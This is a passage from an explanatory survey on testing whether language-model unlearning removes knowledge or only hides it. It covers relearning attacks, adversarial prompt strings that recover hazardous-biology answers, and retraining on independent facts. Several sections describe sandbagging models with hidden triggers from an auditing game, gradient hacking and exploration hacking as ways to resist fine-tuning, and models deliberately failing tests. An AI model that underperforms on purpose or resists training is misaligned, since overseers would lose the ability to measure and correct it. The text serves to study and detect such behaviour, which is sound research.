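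Training on poor demonstrations did not fully restore the locked models' performance, however many demonstrations were used. When the training answers came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but worse than they were with the password.

A more instructive failure came on a task that required explaining what was wrong with a piece of code. The researchers trained the locked model on good reference explanations, but it still scored well below its level with the password. Training it instead on explanations by the strong model it had learned to imitate closed almost the whole gap. The reference explanations were probably written in a way that the model could not easily copy. A tester who had only those explanations to train on would have concluded that the model lacked part of a skill it had.

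Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. The model recovered most of its locked performance on programming. It did much worse in mathematics because it was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at the subject that the model gave too few correct answers to reward.

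All these locks were added by fine-tuning a model that was already capable, and such changes may be unusually shallow. To check, the researchers trained small models of 18 million parameters on a toy task, applying simple functions to numbers. They locked some models from the start of training and others afterwards. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock to the same extent, but still only a small number. Unlearning is also usually a short round of training applied to a finished model, so it is probably more like the locks added afterwards, which were easier to remove.

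#### How far the result carries over to unlearning

The experiments support premise 1 best for knowledge that is intact but switched off. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A password-locked model always has such a prompt, but an unlearned model need not. After RMU, for instance, there may be no wording that avoids the noise in the activations. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their models to be good at the locked tasks, which may have made the hidden behaviour easier to reach than in a model without that training.

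Premise 1 is false for very faint traces, like the one in the one-parameter model. It is plausible only if "knowledge" means something the rest of the model can readily use once training has restored the connection.

### An auditing game

Sandbagging means underperforming on a test on purpose. It matters for unlearning even if no current unlearned model does it, because shallow unlearning may produce the same pattern by accident, as Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. In that study, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, a red team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability, and a blue team had to find them.

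The red team made both sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate one with 8 billion unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. Cedar underperformed on many tests unless a string of reserved tokens came before its instructions. Oak underperformed only on computer-security challenges, and only when the description of its software tools was indented by the usual four spaces instead of two.

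Without training the models, the blue team spent 160 hours and classified one of the five correctly. Cedar was the only model it was confident in recommending for use. The team then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune. For each test it tried, it took one correct solution written by Claude Opus, trained a model on it repeatedly and kept the version that improved most. Cedar improved so much on so many tests that the team identified it. The team missed Oak because it ran out of time to train on the security challenges. When the researchers trained Oak on those challenges after the game, its score on them rose by about 35 percentage points.

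Training on one correct solution to the task fully unlocked both models, but scores also rose in models that had no hidden abilities.

| Model | Was it sandbagging? | Trained on one example of | Tested on | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | Hard science questions | Security challenges | 17 |
| Oak | Yes, on security challenges | Security challenges | Security challenges | About 35 |
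| Oak | Yes, on security challenges | Reasoning puzzles | Security challenges | 0 |
| Baobab | No | Hard science questions | Hard science questions | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Reasoning puzzles | Reasoning puzzles | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Programming | Reasoning puzzles | 10 |

Baobab's ten-point gain led the blue team to keep suspecting an innocent model. Part of such a gain may be an artefact, because choosing the highest-scoring of many versions favours lucky ones. Another part may be real ability that the model had not been using, for instance because it reasoned carelessly or laid out its answer badly. This also counts as hidden knowledge in the broad sense, which includes knowledge that nobody deliberately concealed. But some gains came from teaching the model something new. In a test of noughts and crosses, one demonstration raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, because the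 opponent always played the same way and the models only had to repeat the moves they had seen.

Even in a sandbagging model, the gain from further training does not measure how much the model was hiding. The right indentation raised Oak's score on the security challenges by only 13 points. If that unlocked everything Oak was hiding, at least 20 of the 35 points gained through training came from something else. Training an unlearned model may likewise teach it how to handle the test as well as bring back what it had forgotten. Until the tester knows how much the same training would help a model that never had the knowledge, a rise in the unlearned model's score is weak evidence that the knowledge was still there.

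The zero in the table shows that training can fail to recover an ability a model has. Training raised Oak's score on the reasoning puzzles by seven points but did not improve its score on the security challenges, even though Oak had the ability to do better. An unlearned model also performs badly on a single subject, so training it on something else may leave its hidden knowledge untouched. Taylor and colleagues also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, a method that had unlocked password-locked models in earlier studies. The refusals almost disappeared, but no hidden ability emerged and most scores fell. In the earlier studies, the training requests had often been much closer to the tests.

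### Can a model fail on purpose and survive the training?

A model that recognises a test can give wrong answers to ordinary questions without penalty. Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, therefore distrusts evaluating advanced models without training them. He has much more confidence in randomly splitting a set of questions in two, fine-tuning the model on one part and scoring it on the other. The two parts are then independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.).

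Suppose a model knows the answers but deliberately gets them wrong. Each wrong answer to a training question raises the loss, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Dropping the deliberate mistakes is a small change that lowers the loss on all the training questions at once, so training should find it quickly. The held-out questions are of the same kind, so the model has no general way to distinguish them from the training questions and start failing again. For this reason, Roger expects the test he designed with Deeb, which also trains and scores a model on questions from the same source, to be fairly robust to sandbagging.

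Hubinger argues that a model would need gradient hacking to survive this, which means thinking in ways that influence how training changes its weights. For example, it might commit itself to failing badly at the training task whenever it notices that its goals have changed. Any small change to its goals would then increase the loss, so training would steer away from that change. Hubinger thinks this requires detailed knowledge of how training acts on the model itself, so he thinks i.i.d. tests can probably be trusted until models are well beyond human ability. He makes an exception for models that can edit their own weights or record commitments in a database.

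*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* argues that a model of roughly human ability should find it hard to resist fine-tuning, because developers have struggled to make models resistant themselves. Developers can alter the weights directly, while a model can influence them only through its own activations and outputs. Yet several hundred steps of further training undid TAR, one of the leading methods. The argument covers only supervised training, in which the model learns from given answers, and it would no longer hold if someone found a lasting defence. A reader's comment on the post adds that reinforcement learning might leave behind a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger, and that supervised training might not remove it unless the trainer knew the trigger.

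Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025) accepts much of this but warns of "more boring failures". In its example, a tester randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model colludes with other models to sandbag on only one task, and that task lands in the test set, the model is never trained on it. A random split reliably produces similar sets only when there are many tasks. Even with a large training set, rare sandbagging may survive because it adds so little to the loss.

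Long answers pose a further problem. During supervised training, the model continues text that somebody else wrote, but during the test it continues its own. A model that can distinguish the two could imitate good answers in training and still fail the test. This is a minor problem for forgotten facts. If the answer is a single letter, the model has no earlier text of its own to recognise.

Reinforcement learning has its own weakness, which is that it can strengthen only what the model tries. If the model never attempts a good answer, there is nothing to reward. Hubinger calls this exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform in this way, and the models successfully resisted attempts to bring out their abilities through reinforcement learning. Another Redwood Research post, *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, describes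 being "highly uncertain" about how hard sandbagging is to prevent, and predicts that training will remove it easily in some domains and hardly at all in others.

Multiple-choice questions about facts seem to be among the easier domains to test, because the right answers are known, there can be hundreds of questions, and they are easy to split at random. The 7-billion-parameter models in most unlearning studies are also unlikely to be capable of gradient hacking, so when one fails to recover, too few examples or badly chosen settings are a more likely explanation than deliberate resistance.

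### How far one failed attack should change the verdict

Suppose a developer claims to have removed some knowledge from a model. A tester starts out 90% sure that the knowledge is only hidden, and tries to recover it by fine-tuning. If the knowledge is hidden, the attempt fails 10% of the time. If it is absent, the attempt fails 95% of the time, and in the other 5% the knowledge seems to return because of a lucky score or because the fine-tuning accidentally taught it. These numbers are invented for illustration.

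The attack fails. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the knowledge is hidden rather than absent become

$$\frac{0.90}{0.10}\times\frac{0.10}{0.95}\approx 0.95$$

which is a probability of about 49%. A fairly good attack has failed, and the tester should still regard the question as a coin toss. The effect of another failed attack depends on what it has in common with the one before.

| Result | Probability that the knowledge is hidden |
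|---|---|
| No attack yet | 90% |
| One failed attack | 49% |
| Two failed attacks, fully correlated | 49% |
| Two failed attacks; the later one misses half of the hidden knowledge that the earlier one missed | 33% |
| Two failed attacks, independent | 9% |
| Three failed attacks, all independent | 1% |

"Independent" means that if we already know whether the knowledge is hidden or absent, the result of one attack doesn't help us predict the result of the other. If the attacks are fully correlated, the later one always has the same result as the earlier one, so there is no point in running it.

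The example also shows why a successful recovery is stronger evidence than a failed one. If the attack had succeeded, the probability of hidden knowledge would have risen from 90% to 99.4%. If the tester then used more questions and better training data to reduce false recoveries from 5% to 0.1%, a success would be fifty times stronger as evidence. A failure, however, would lower the probability only to 47% instead of 49%, because its strength as evidence depends mainly on how often the attack misses knowledge that is present.

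That miss rate is hard to establish. If it were 50% instead of 10%, one failed attack would leave an 83% probability of hidden knowledge. A tester can estimate the rate by attacking models in which knowledge was deliberately hidden, but few such models exist, and they may be easier to unlock than real cases. One good demonstration unlocked both Cedar and Oak, yet two successes in two attempts are statistically compatible with a miss rate as high as 78%. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot offer quantitative guarantees.

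Oak shows how misleading correlated failures can be. During the game, the blue team trained it on reasoning puzzles and on programming, and neither improved its score on the security challenges. Both failed for the same reason, since neither kind of training involved the situation in which Oak underperformed. Counting them as independent failures would have made them look like strong evidence that Oak had no hidden ability there. Similarly, the training against refusals failed at every learning rate Taylor and colleagues tried, and adding more answers from Llama-7B never fully unlocked Greenblatt and colleagues' models.

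Repeating an attack with another random seed therefore adds little evidence. A new attack has to change whatever might have made the earlier one fail. If the earlier training examples were on a related subject, the tester should use examples on the forgotten subject itself, and if there were only ten examples, the tester should use several hundred. Other runs should use differently written answers, try a wide range of learning rates, and include training that changes all the weights as well as only a few.

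Even this has a limit, because all these attacks use fine-tuning. Suppose that in 5% of the cases where knowledge is hidden, no fine-tuning of any kind can bring it out. If the probability that the knowledge is hidden again starts at 90%, it can never fall below 31%, however many fine-tuning runs fail. To get below that, the tester needs a method that does not rely on retraining, such as using a classifier to look for the answer in the model's activations.

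## Measuring how fast forgotten material is relearned

The simplest way to test an unlearned model by further training is to teach it the forgotten material again and see how quickly it learns. The training text may be the forget set itself, other text on the same subject, or unrelated text. Every few steps, the tester asks the model questions about the forgotten material and plots its accuracy against the number of training steps or examples. The tester then gives the same training and questions to a control, a comparable model that never saw the forget set. If the unlearned model's accuracy rises much faster than the control's, the most likely reason is that some knowledge of the material remained in its weights.

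The number of different examples limits how much the training can have taught, while the number of steps shows how much the weights had to change. The two numbers differ because one step typically uses a batch of 16 or 32 examples, and a tester can go through the same ten examples fifty times. A result after "one epoch", meaning one pass through the training text, depends on the text's length, since 400 examples give ten times as many steps as 40.

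### Savings

Psychologists have used this idea since the nineteenth century. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published experiments on his own memory in 1885, learned lists of meaningless syllables by heart, waited, and learned them again. Relearning usually took him less time, even when he could no longer recite the list. His measure of what he had kept was the savings:

$$\text{savings} = \frac{\text{time first needed} - \text{time needed to relearn}}{\text{time first needed}}$$

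Someone who needs 20 minutes to learn a list and 15 to relearn it a month later has savings of 5/20, or 25%. But people also get better at learning lists. If the same person now needs 16 minutes for a new list of the same length, practice explains four of the five minutes saved. Compared with the new list, the savings are 1/16, or about 6%.

Nobody knows how long a model first took to learn a given fact during pretraining, so the comparison has to come from the never-trained control. If the control needs *N*₀ steps to reach a chosen accuracy and the unlearned model needs *N*₁, the savings are (*N*₀ − *N*₁)/*N*₀. Some invented numbers show how much the savings depend on *N*₀.

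| Steps to 80% accuracy, unlearned model | Steps to 80% accuracy, control | Savings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 75% | The model still held much of the knowledge |
| 10 | 11 | 9% | The material is easy to learn |
| 60 | 40 | −50% | Unlearning has made the model a slower learner of this material |

Without the control, the first two cases look identical. The third shows that damage can slow relearning regardless of what the weights still contain. Savings near zero do not prove ignorance either, since the one-parameter model of Rosati and colleagues showed almost no savings but still held its label.

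### Recovery from very little text

Relearning became a standard test because some models needed so little training to recover what they had been made to forget. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studied a model that had been made to forget hazardous biology using RMU. According to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the unlearned model answered 29.9% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, which rose to 62.4% after fine-tuning on five samples from the retain set. The original model answered 64.4% correctly.

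Fine-tuning on five samples thus restored 94% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, or about 410 correct answers. Five samples from outside the forget set can hardly contain the answers to 410 questions on hazardous biology, so most of that knowledge was almost certainly still in the weights.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) reported a similar recovery in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, this time of a text. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), Hu's team made a model forget a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then fine-tuned it on character descriptions written by a GPT model. The descriptions gave general facts, such as Harry's date of birth, and did not include the passage, but the model still reproduced it. Researchers call this benign relearning because the training text is harmless and an unsuspecting user might well fine-tune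 on it.

### Sentence form matters more than topic

The BLUR benchmark, also by Hu and colleagues, ranks relearning texts by how close they are to the forgotten subject. In the Harry Potter case, the closest text describes Harry, the next is about wizards and magic in general, and the most distant is "Lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use as filler. The model recovered more when the text was closer to the subject. This seemed to confirm the obvious explanation that text about Harry Potter reactivates other knowledge about Harry Potter.

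Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that the comparison was unfair. The texts differed in length and BLUR scored the models after one epoch, so some models had received more training steps than others. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a score taken at a fixed point could miss its peak. When they trained on every text for the same number of steps and took the best score during training, the closest texts lost most of their advantage. In the Harry Potter case, even training on Lorem ipsum brought back about as much as training on the description of Harry.

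The model's higher score after training on lorem ipsum is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks, even though lorem ipsum cannot have taught it anything about Harry Potter. The score is ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the wording of a reference answer, here the original model's, reappears in the same order. If unlearning has left a model producing gibberish, any training that gets it writing normal sentences again can raise the overlap without restoring any facts. Taking the best of many scores also favours models whose scores fluctuate a lot.

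A cleaner experiment on TOFU avoids both the gibberish problem and the guesswork. Yoon, Hong and colleagues made a Llama-2-7B model forget ten invented authors by gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. They then tested it on questions that give an author's birthplace and date of birth and ask for the full name. A reply counted only if it contained the exact full name. They tried two relearning texts:

- The same-topic text had all the other questions about the ten forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.
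- The same-form text had questions asking for a full name, but about authors from the retain set.

Under all three methods, the same-form text brought back more names than the same-topic text. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-topic text recovered no names even with many relearning steps, while the same-form text recovered some within a few steps. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than the other two methods, but the same-form text restored them completely.

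Training on the same-topic text failed to bring the names back, even though that text contains the answers. Its question about Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace gives his full name, and the reply links it to Kuwait City. Training on the same-form text did bring the names back, although that text contains none of the ten and so could not have taught them.

The researchers explain this by dividing each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and a keyword, the name itself. During unlearning, the loss rose faster on the template than on the name. Gradient ascent and the other methods had mostly taught the model to avoid one way of starting the sentence. Training on other authors' names restored that opening, and the model then completed it with the forgotten name. In the unlearned model, the weight changes from training on text of the same form were also much closer in direction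 to those from training on the forgotten answers.

Recovery from the same-form text is therefore excellent evidence that the model still held the names. A failure to recover them is weaker evidence that they were gone, because a fine-tuning text on the right subject can still be unsuitable if its sentences have the wrong form. A tester who had used only the same-topic text after 50 steps of gradient ascent would have concluded that the names were gone. The training technique matters too. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, brought names back faster than training all the weights.

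They also based a defence on this finding. Before unlearning, they had GPT-4o rewrite the name questions in many forms. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on these, fine-tuning on the same-form text no longer recovered any names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, with a ROUGE score of 0.41 on the retained authors instead of 0.10. Unlearning now suppressed the names about as strongly as the words around them.

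This may be better forgetting, but the questions used in the relearning attack were also less similar to those used for unlearning. Their average similarity had fallen from 0.45 to 0.22, on a scale where 1 means identical strings. A fairer test would also include relearning texts written in the new forms.

### The test may teach

Training on the forget set teaches the model the answers. Feng and colleagues object that even training text that never mentions the tested facts may teach the model something that helps it guess them.

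They demonstrated this with Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, so it cannot have been trained on TOFU's invented authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of the 200 authors, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. They describe the held-out questions as concerning different people, so the answers should have been impossible to learn from the training questions, but accuracy on them still rose significantly. If Phi-1.5 had been an unlearned model, a tester would have counted that rise as recovered knowledge.

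Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to spurious correlations in TOFU. A model could often guess a birthplace from an invented name, and when one process generates all the questions, the right options may resemble each other in length or tone. Fine-tuning may also teach a small model how to answer multiple-choice questions.

The objection applies most strongly to tests that train on hundreds of questions in the same format as the final test. It hardly applies to the recovery of exact names from the same-form text, because no general pattern in the questions would let a model produce the full name "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". The recovery from five samples falls between these cases. Five samples can teach a model little, but only a control could show how many of the 32 points came from learning the format better.

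#### Can a prompt teach as well?

Feng and colleagues extend the objection to attacks that never change the weights. Łucki and colleagues also searched for a 100-token string that would make the unlearned model answer any question placed after it. The best string raised accuracy on WMDP biology to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, each token can carry about 15 bits (log₂ 32,000), so the whole string can carry about 1,500 bits. Naming one of four options takes two bits, so the string is long enough to contain the answers to 55% of 1,300 questions, which would take about 1,430 bits.

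This calculation gives only an upper limit on how much information the string carried. Łucki and colleagues built the string from fewer than ten questions, which give no information about the answers to the rest. But their search also pulled the unlearned model's activations towards those of the original model, which could answer the questions, so some information could have come from that model.

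To show that such a transfer is possible, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised it. They then used this copy and seven of the questions to build a string. When they gave the string to the ordinary model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as proof that a prompt can inject knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show whether the string added knowledge or helped the model use knowledge it already had.

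#### When the test misses knowledge

The format of the relearning data can also hide knowledge. Feng and colleagues tested two models, one unlearned with NPO on multiple-choice questions and the other with RMU on full documents. They retrained each on both kinds of text. Recovery generally took fewer samples when the relearning text had the same format as the unlearning text. A tester who doesn't know which format the developer used may therefore pick a different one and mistake slow recovery for ignorance.

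The result also depends on how answers are scored. After fine-tuning, the models tended to regain their original accuracy when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the four letters, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, particularly after NPO. With an attacking string of the kind Łucki and colleagues used, accuracy was 53.9% by letter but only 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out. Accuracy at picking the right letter therefore overstates what the attack has recovered for someone who wants usable instructions from the model.

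Feng and colleagues propose two principles for better tests. "Minimal information injection" means that the test should add as little information as possible to the model, and "downstream task awareness" means that it should cover the ways in which people will really use the model. They also make three practical recommendations:

- Testers should state an injection budget, a limit on the information that an attack may add, measured for instance in bits.
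- They should report leakage across several formats, so that a model cannot pass by failing at only one.
- They should check for memorised text, for example by dividing the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. A high ratio after unlearning is strong evidence of failure, but a low one proves nothing.

A fine-tuning budget limits how much a model can learn during the test, but it doesn't measure how much the model learned. In the Phi-1.5 experiment, nobody could have predicted from the 100 training questions how far accuracy on the others would rise. Deeb and Roger try to prevent this problem by scoring the model only on facts independent of those it is retrained on, but a tester needs a control to measure how much the retraining taught the model.

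### The price of a control

On TOFU, a control is easy to set up because a tester can put the retain model through the same fine-tuning. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) produced a retain model from Llama-2-7B in about 20 minutes in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*.

A control for knowledge from pretraining is expensive, because a developer would have to pretrain the control model from scratch. Lu and colleagues cite a cost of more than $100 million for training GPT-4. Developers who filter their pretraining data produce such controls, but usually for only a few subjects and at modest scale.

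Some substitutes take less compute. One is a model older than the facts, as Phi-1.5 is for TOFU, but this works only for recent facts, and an older model may learn more slowly for other reasons. Another is a set of invented facts of the same kind as the forgotten ones, equivalent to Ebbinghaus's new list. The tester teaches both sets to the unlearned model and compares how fast it learns them. Because both sets go into the same model, general damage from unlearning affects both. But invented facts never match the real ones exactly. A real fact about a virus fits with the model's other knowledge of viruses, which may make it easier to learn than an invented one even if the model has truly lost it.

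### Two recent methods under the test

Papers that present a new unlearning method now often include a relearning test, and two from 2026 show how much the test's design affects the conclusion. DareU, a method from Lu and colleagues, first trains a classifier to recognise whose data a reply comes from. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for replies that the classifier does not trace to the people who want their data removed.

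The DareU paper tested relearning by removing 10% of TOFU from Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuning the unlearned model on the forget set itself. This fine-tuning can teach the material again, so recovery alone can't show that the model still had hidden knowledge of it. But the paper also compared the result with a model retrained without the forget set and with other unlearning methods. It reports that DareU resisted relearning better than gradient ascent, NPO and training the model to say "I don't know". Models unlearned with those three methods rapidly recovered the forgotten material.

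The comparison with the other methods is hard to interpret because Lu and colleagues plot each model's gain in ROUGE from its own starting point, and these starting points differed greatly.

| Model | ROUGE on the forget set before relearning | Gain needed to match the original model's 0.908 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.381 | 0.527 |
| DareU | 0.407 | 0.501 |
| NPO | 0.286 | 0.622 |
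| Trained to say "I don't know" | 0.028 | 0.880 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.908 |

The retrained model has no information about these authors and still scores 0.381, because a wrong answer in the right style shares many words with the correct one. After gradient ascent, the model produced only gibberish, so it could gain 0.38 by learning to write normal answers again, without learning anything about the authors. DareU had the least to regain of the models in the table, so a flatter curve was to be expected.

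DareU and the retrained model started almost level, which makes that comparison much fairer. Lu and colleagues say that DareU "naturally falls short of" the retrained model in resisting relearning. DareU shows savings in Ebbinghaus's sense, and the natural explanation is that the weights still held some knowledge of the authors. Yet Lu and colleagues list this test among those that validate DareU's "genuine unlearning ability". The evidence supports the more modest claim that DareU brings the model's ordinary answers close to those of a retrained model but leaves the model with some head start in relearning.

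Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, make a more cautious claim about their method. BLADE repeatedly repairs the model's performance on the retain set and then makes its predictions on the forget set more uncertain. It stops raising the uncertainty at a token once it is high enough. They tested relearning by fine-tuning for one epoch on the forget set, using TOFU, Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and one random seed. If they used batches of 32, as they did for the other methods, one epoch was only two steps on the smallest forget set and 13 on the largest.

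The score combines performance on retained knowledge with how improbable the forgotten answers have become and how much they differ from the originals. After relearning, it fell by an average of 69% for BLADE, from about 0.82 to roughly 0.25, and by 61% for PDU, BLADE's strongest competitor. On the 1-billion-parameter model, SimNPO scored about 0.25 even without relearning, and it still gave the forgotten answers an average probability of around 0.85.

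This result shows poor resistance to relearning, but it doesn't show that BLADE had left the knowledge in the weights, because the training text again contained all the answers. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues give the retrained model's score only before relearning. On the smallest forget set, the 1-billion-parameter retrained model scored 0.655 and BLADE 0.808, because BLADE makes the right answers less probable than they are for a model that has never seen them. A fall of 19% would only have brought BLADE level with the retrained model. We can't tell how much of the remaining fall comes from hidden knowledge and how much from ordinary learning without putting the retrained model through the same epoch.

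Toufikuzzaman and colleagues concede that BLADE is susceptible to relearning and claim resistance only against attackers limited to sending it prompts. An attacker with the weights may not need to retrain the model at all. BLADE uses LoRA, so all its changes are in small added matrices, which amount to about 0.2% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model. Switching these off restores the original model, which the researchers count as a practical benefit. As long as the matrices are stored separately, the original weights still contain everything the model was supposed to forget, even if the combined model relearns it slowly.

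## Retraining on independent facts

In October 2024, Deeb and Roger designed a test that removes most of the doubt about whether retraining a model recovered the answers or taught them again. It uses a list of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980. The developer randomly splits the list into two parts, T and V, and makes the model unlearn both. An attacker then gets the unlearned model's weights and the facts in T, and tries to recover the facts in V.

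Deeb and Roger study one attack, retraining on T (RTT). The attacker fine-tunes the model on T, and the tester then scores it on V. Because the dates in T don't help a model guess those in V, a model that reliably gets V right must have got the answers from its weights.

Training on T can affect V because the developer applied the same unlearning method to both. If that method mainly trained the model to answer wrongly in some general way, such as by getting dates wrong, then training it to give the right dates for T should also correct the dates it gives for V. Because the facts are independent, the tester can also train on hundreds of them several times. If they overlapped, the tester would have to stop after a few examples or risk teaching the model the answers.

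Deeb and Roger write the developer's goal as

$$U^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_{U}\ \max_{\text{Attack}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\Big[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big]$$

Read from the inside out, the formula applies the method *U* to the original weights θ to make the model forget T and V together, lets an attack use T to change the result, and measures accuracy on V, averaged over random splits. Each unlearning method's score is the accuracy reached by the attack that recovers the most, and the best method, *U*\*, has the lowest score. RTT is one possible attack, so the accuracy it reaches is a lower bound on the method's score.

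### Four sets of facts

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and four sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Dataset | Example of a fact | Where the model learned it | Why T should not help with V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 | Pretraining | The events are unrelated |
| MMLU | The moving coil of a dynamometer wattmeter needs a circuit with high resistance | Pretraining | T and V come from different groups of subjects |
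| WMDP-Deduped | The "seccomp" mode in Linux restricts a process's system calls | Pretraining | Deeb and Roger removed overlapping questions |
| Random Birthdays | Aidan Li was born in 1965 | Fine-tuning before the test | The names and years are random |

WMDP needed the most work. Some of its questions are nearly identical, and others test a skill, such as predicting what code will return. Deeb and Roger removed these with keyword searches and an automatic similarity measure, which they set so strictly that only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions remained. Most of the discarded questions were probably harmless, but strict filtering makes it less likely that training on T teaches the model the answers to V.

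Each dataset has five parts of 157 questions. Four parts (628 questions) make up T and the fifth is V. Deeb and Roger ran every test with two different choices of V and averaged the results, which leaves a margin of error of at most about 5.5 percentage points. In each run, they tried six learning rates, trained for six passes through T and kept the highest accuracy, which inflates the scores a little.

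They compared three unlearning methods. Two of them, gradient difference and RMU, were already in use. The third, which they call Random Incorrect Answer, trains the model on sentences that state the wrong options as true. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on the retained material fell by at most 5% of its original value.

Unlearning used facts stated in ordinary sentences, which GPT-4o had written from the questions, but RTT and the final test used multiple choice. This difference in format probably made recovery harder, as it generally did in Feng and colleagues' experiments. RTT worked best when the model trained on the question with both the letter and the text of the answer. This fits Greenblatt and colleagues' suggestion that the letter alone gives a model too little to learn from.

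### Pretrained facts came back

For the three datasets of pretrained facts, RTT brought accuracy on V back close to its original level. To summarise the results, Deeb and Roger define a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after RTT}}$$

The original model goes through the same retraining so that any general benefit from practising the question format appears in both models' results. Every unlearning method had a recovery rate of at least 88% on the pretrained facts.

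The need to protect the model's other abilities does not fully explain why the methods failed. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the Years dataset until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, which made the model useless for other purposes. Even then, accuracy on the forgotten facts was high after RTT, so the model still held most of the dates. RTT also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the unlearned Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had released themselves.

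#### Subtracting the guesses

The recovery rate makes a model look less ignorant than it is, because it counts lucky guesses as recovered knowledge. Suppose that after RTT an unlearned model answers 62% of the questions in V correctly and the original model answers 70%. The recovery rate is 62/70, or 89%. But a model that knew none of the answers would still get 25% right by guessing among four options, which gives it a recovery rate of 25/70, or 36%. Subtracting chance from both numbers solves the problem:

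$$\frac{62-25}{70-25} = \frac{37}{45} \approx 82\%$$

On this corrected scale, pure guessing scores 0% and full recovery still scores 100%.

The correction doesn't change the main result. If the original model answers about 65% of the questions correctly, a recovery rate of 88% falls to roughly 80%, so most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

### Facts added by fine-tuning

On Random Birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and Random Incorrect Answer had rates below 35%.

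The 35% rate overstates how many birthdays came back, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 98%, a rate of 35% corresponds to an accuracy of 34%, or only 13% after the correction for chance. Guessing alone produces a lower recovery rate here than in the example above, because the original model knew almost all of the birthdays.

As a control, Deeb and Roger ran RTT on a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its best accuracy on V was 31.2%. Choosing the highest of many scores could explain why this is above 25%. An unlearned model at 34% is only three points above the control, which is within the margin of error. RTT therefore found almost no sign that the birthdays were still in the model after unlearning with these two methods.

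The control directly tests the assumption that T teaches nothing about V. The other three datasets have no equivalent control because Llama's pretraining data contained those facts.

In an early version of the study, RTT did recover the birthdays. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to discover that the random generator had produced some names more than once, with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery after gradient difference and Random Incorrect Answer disappeared, which reversed the conclusion.

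#### What this means for invented facts

A model learns about TOFU's invented authors, like the random birthdays, only through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes rather superficial changes, which are easier to undo than those made by pretraining. A method could therefore completely remove what a model learned about TOFU's authors, yet only hide what it learned about viruses in pretraining. Deeb and Roger recommend testing unlearning methods on facts learned in pretraining.

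Their evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one dataset, and RMU failed even there. Invented facts do not always disappear, either. In the experiment by Yoon, Hong and colleagues, questions about other authors brought back names that a model had supposedly unlearned. Failure on invented facts is probably more informative than success, because a method that cannot remove something the model learned an hour ago is unlikely to remove what the model learned from thousands of web pages.

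*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports quite different results on Random Birthdays for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that originally answered 99.3% of the questions correctly.

| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after RTT | Recovery after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 23.5% | 87.2% | 84% |
| RMU | 36.3% | 88.5% | 85% |
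| Gradient difference | 64.9% | 80.2% | 74% |
| Random Incorrect Answer | 61.7% | 73.8% | 66% |
| NPO | 71.3% | 78.3% | 72% |
| KUnBR | 36.9% | 43.9% | 25% |

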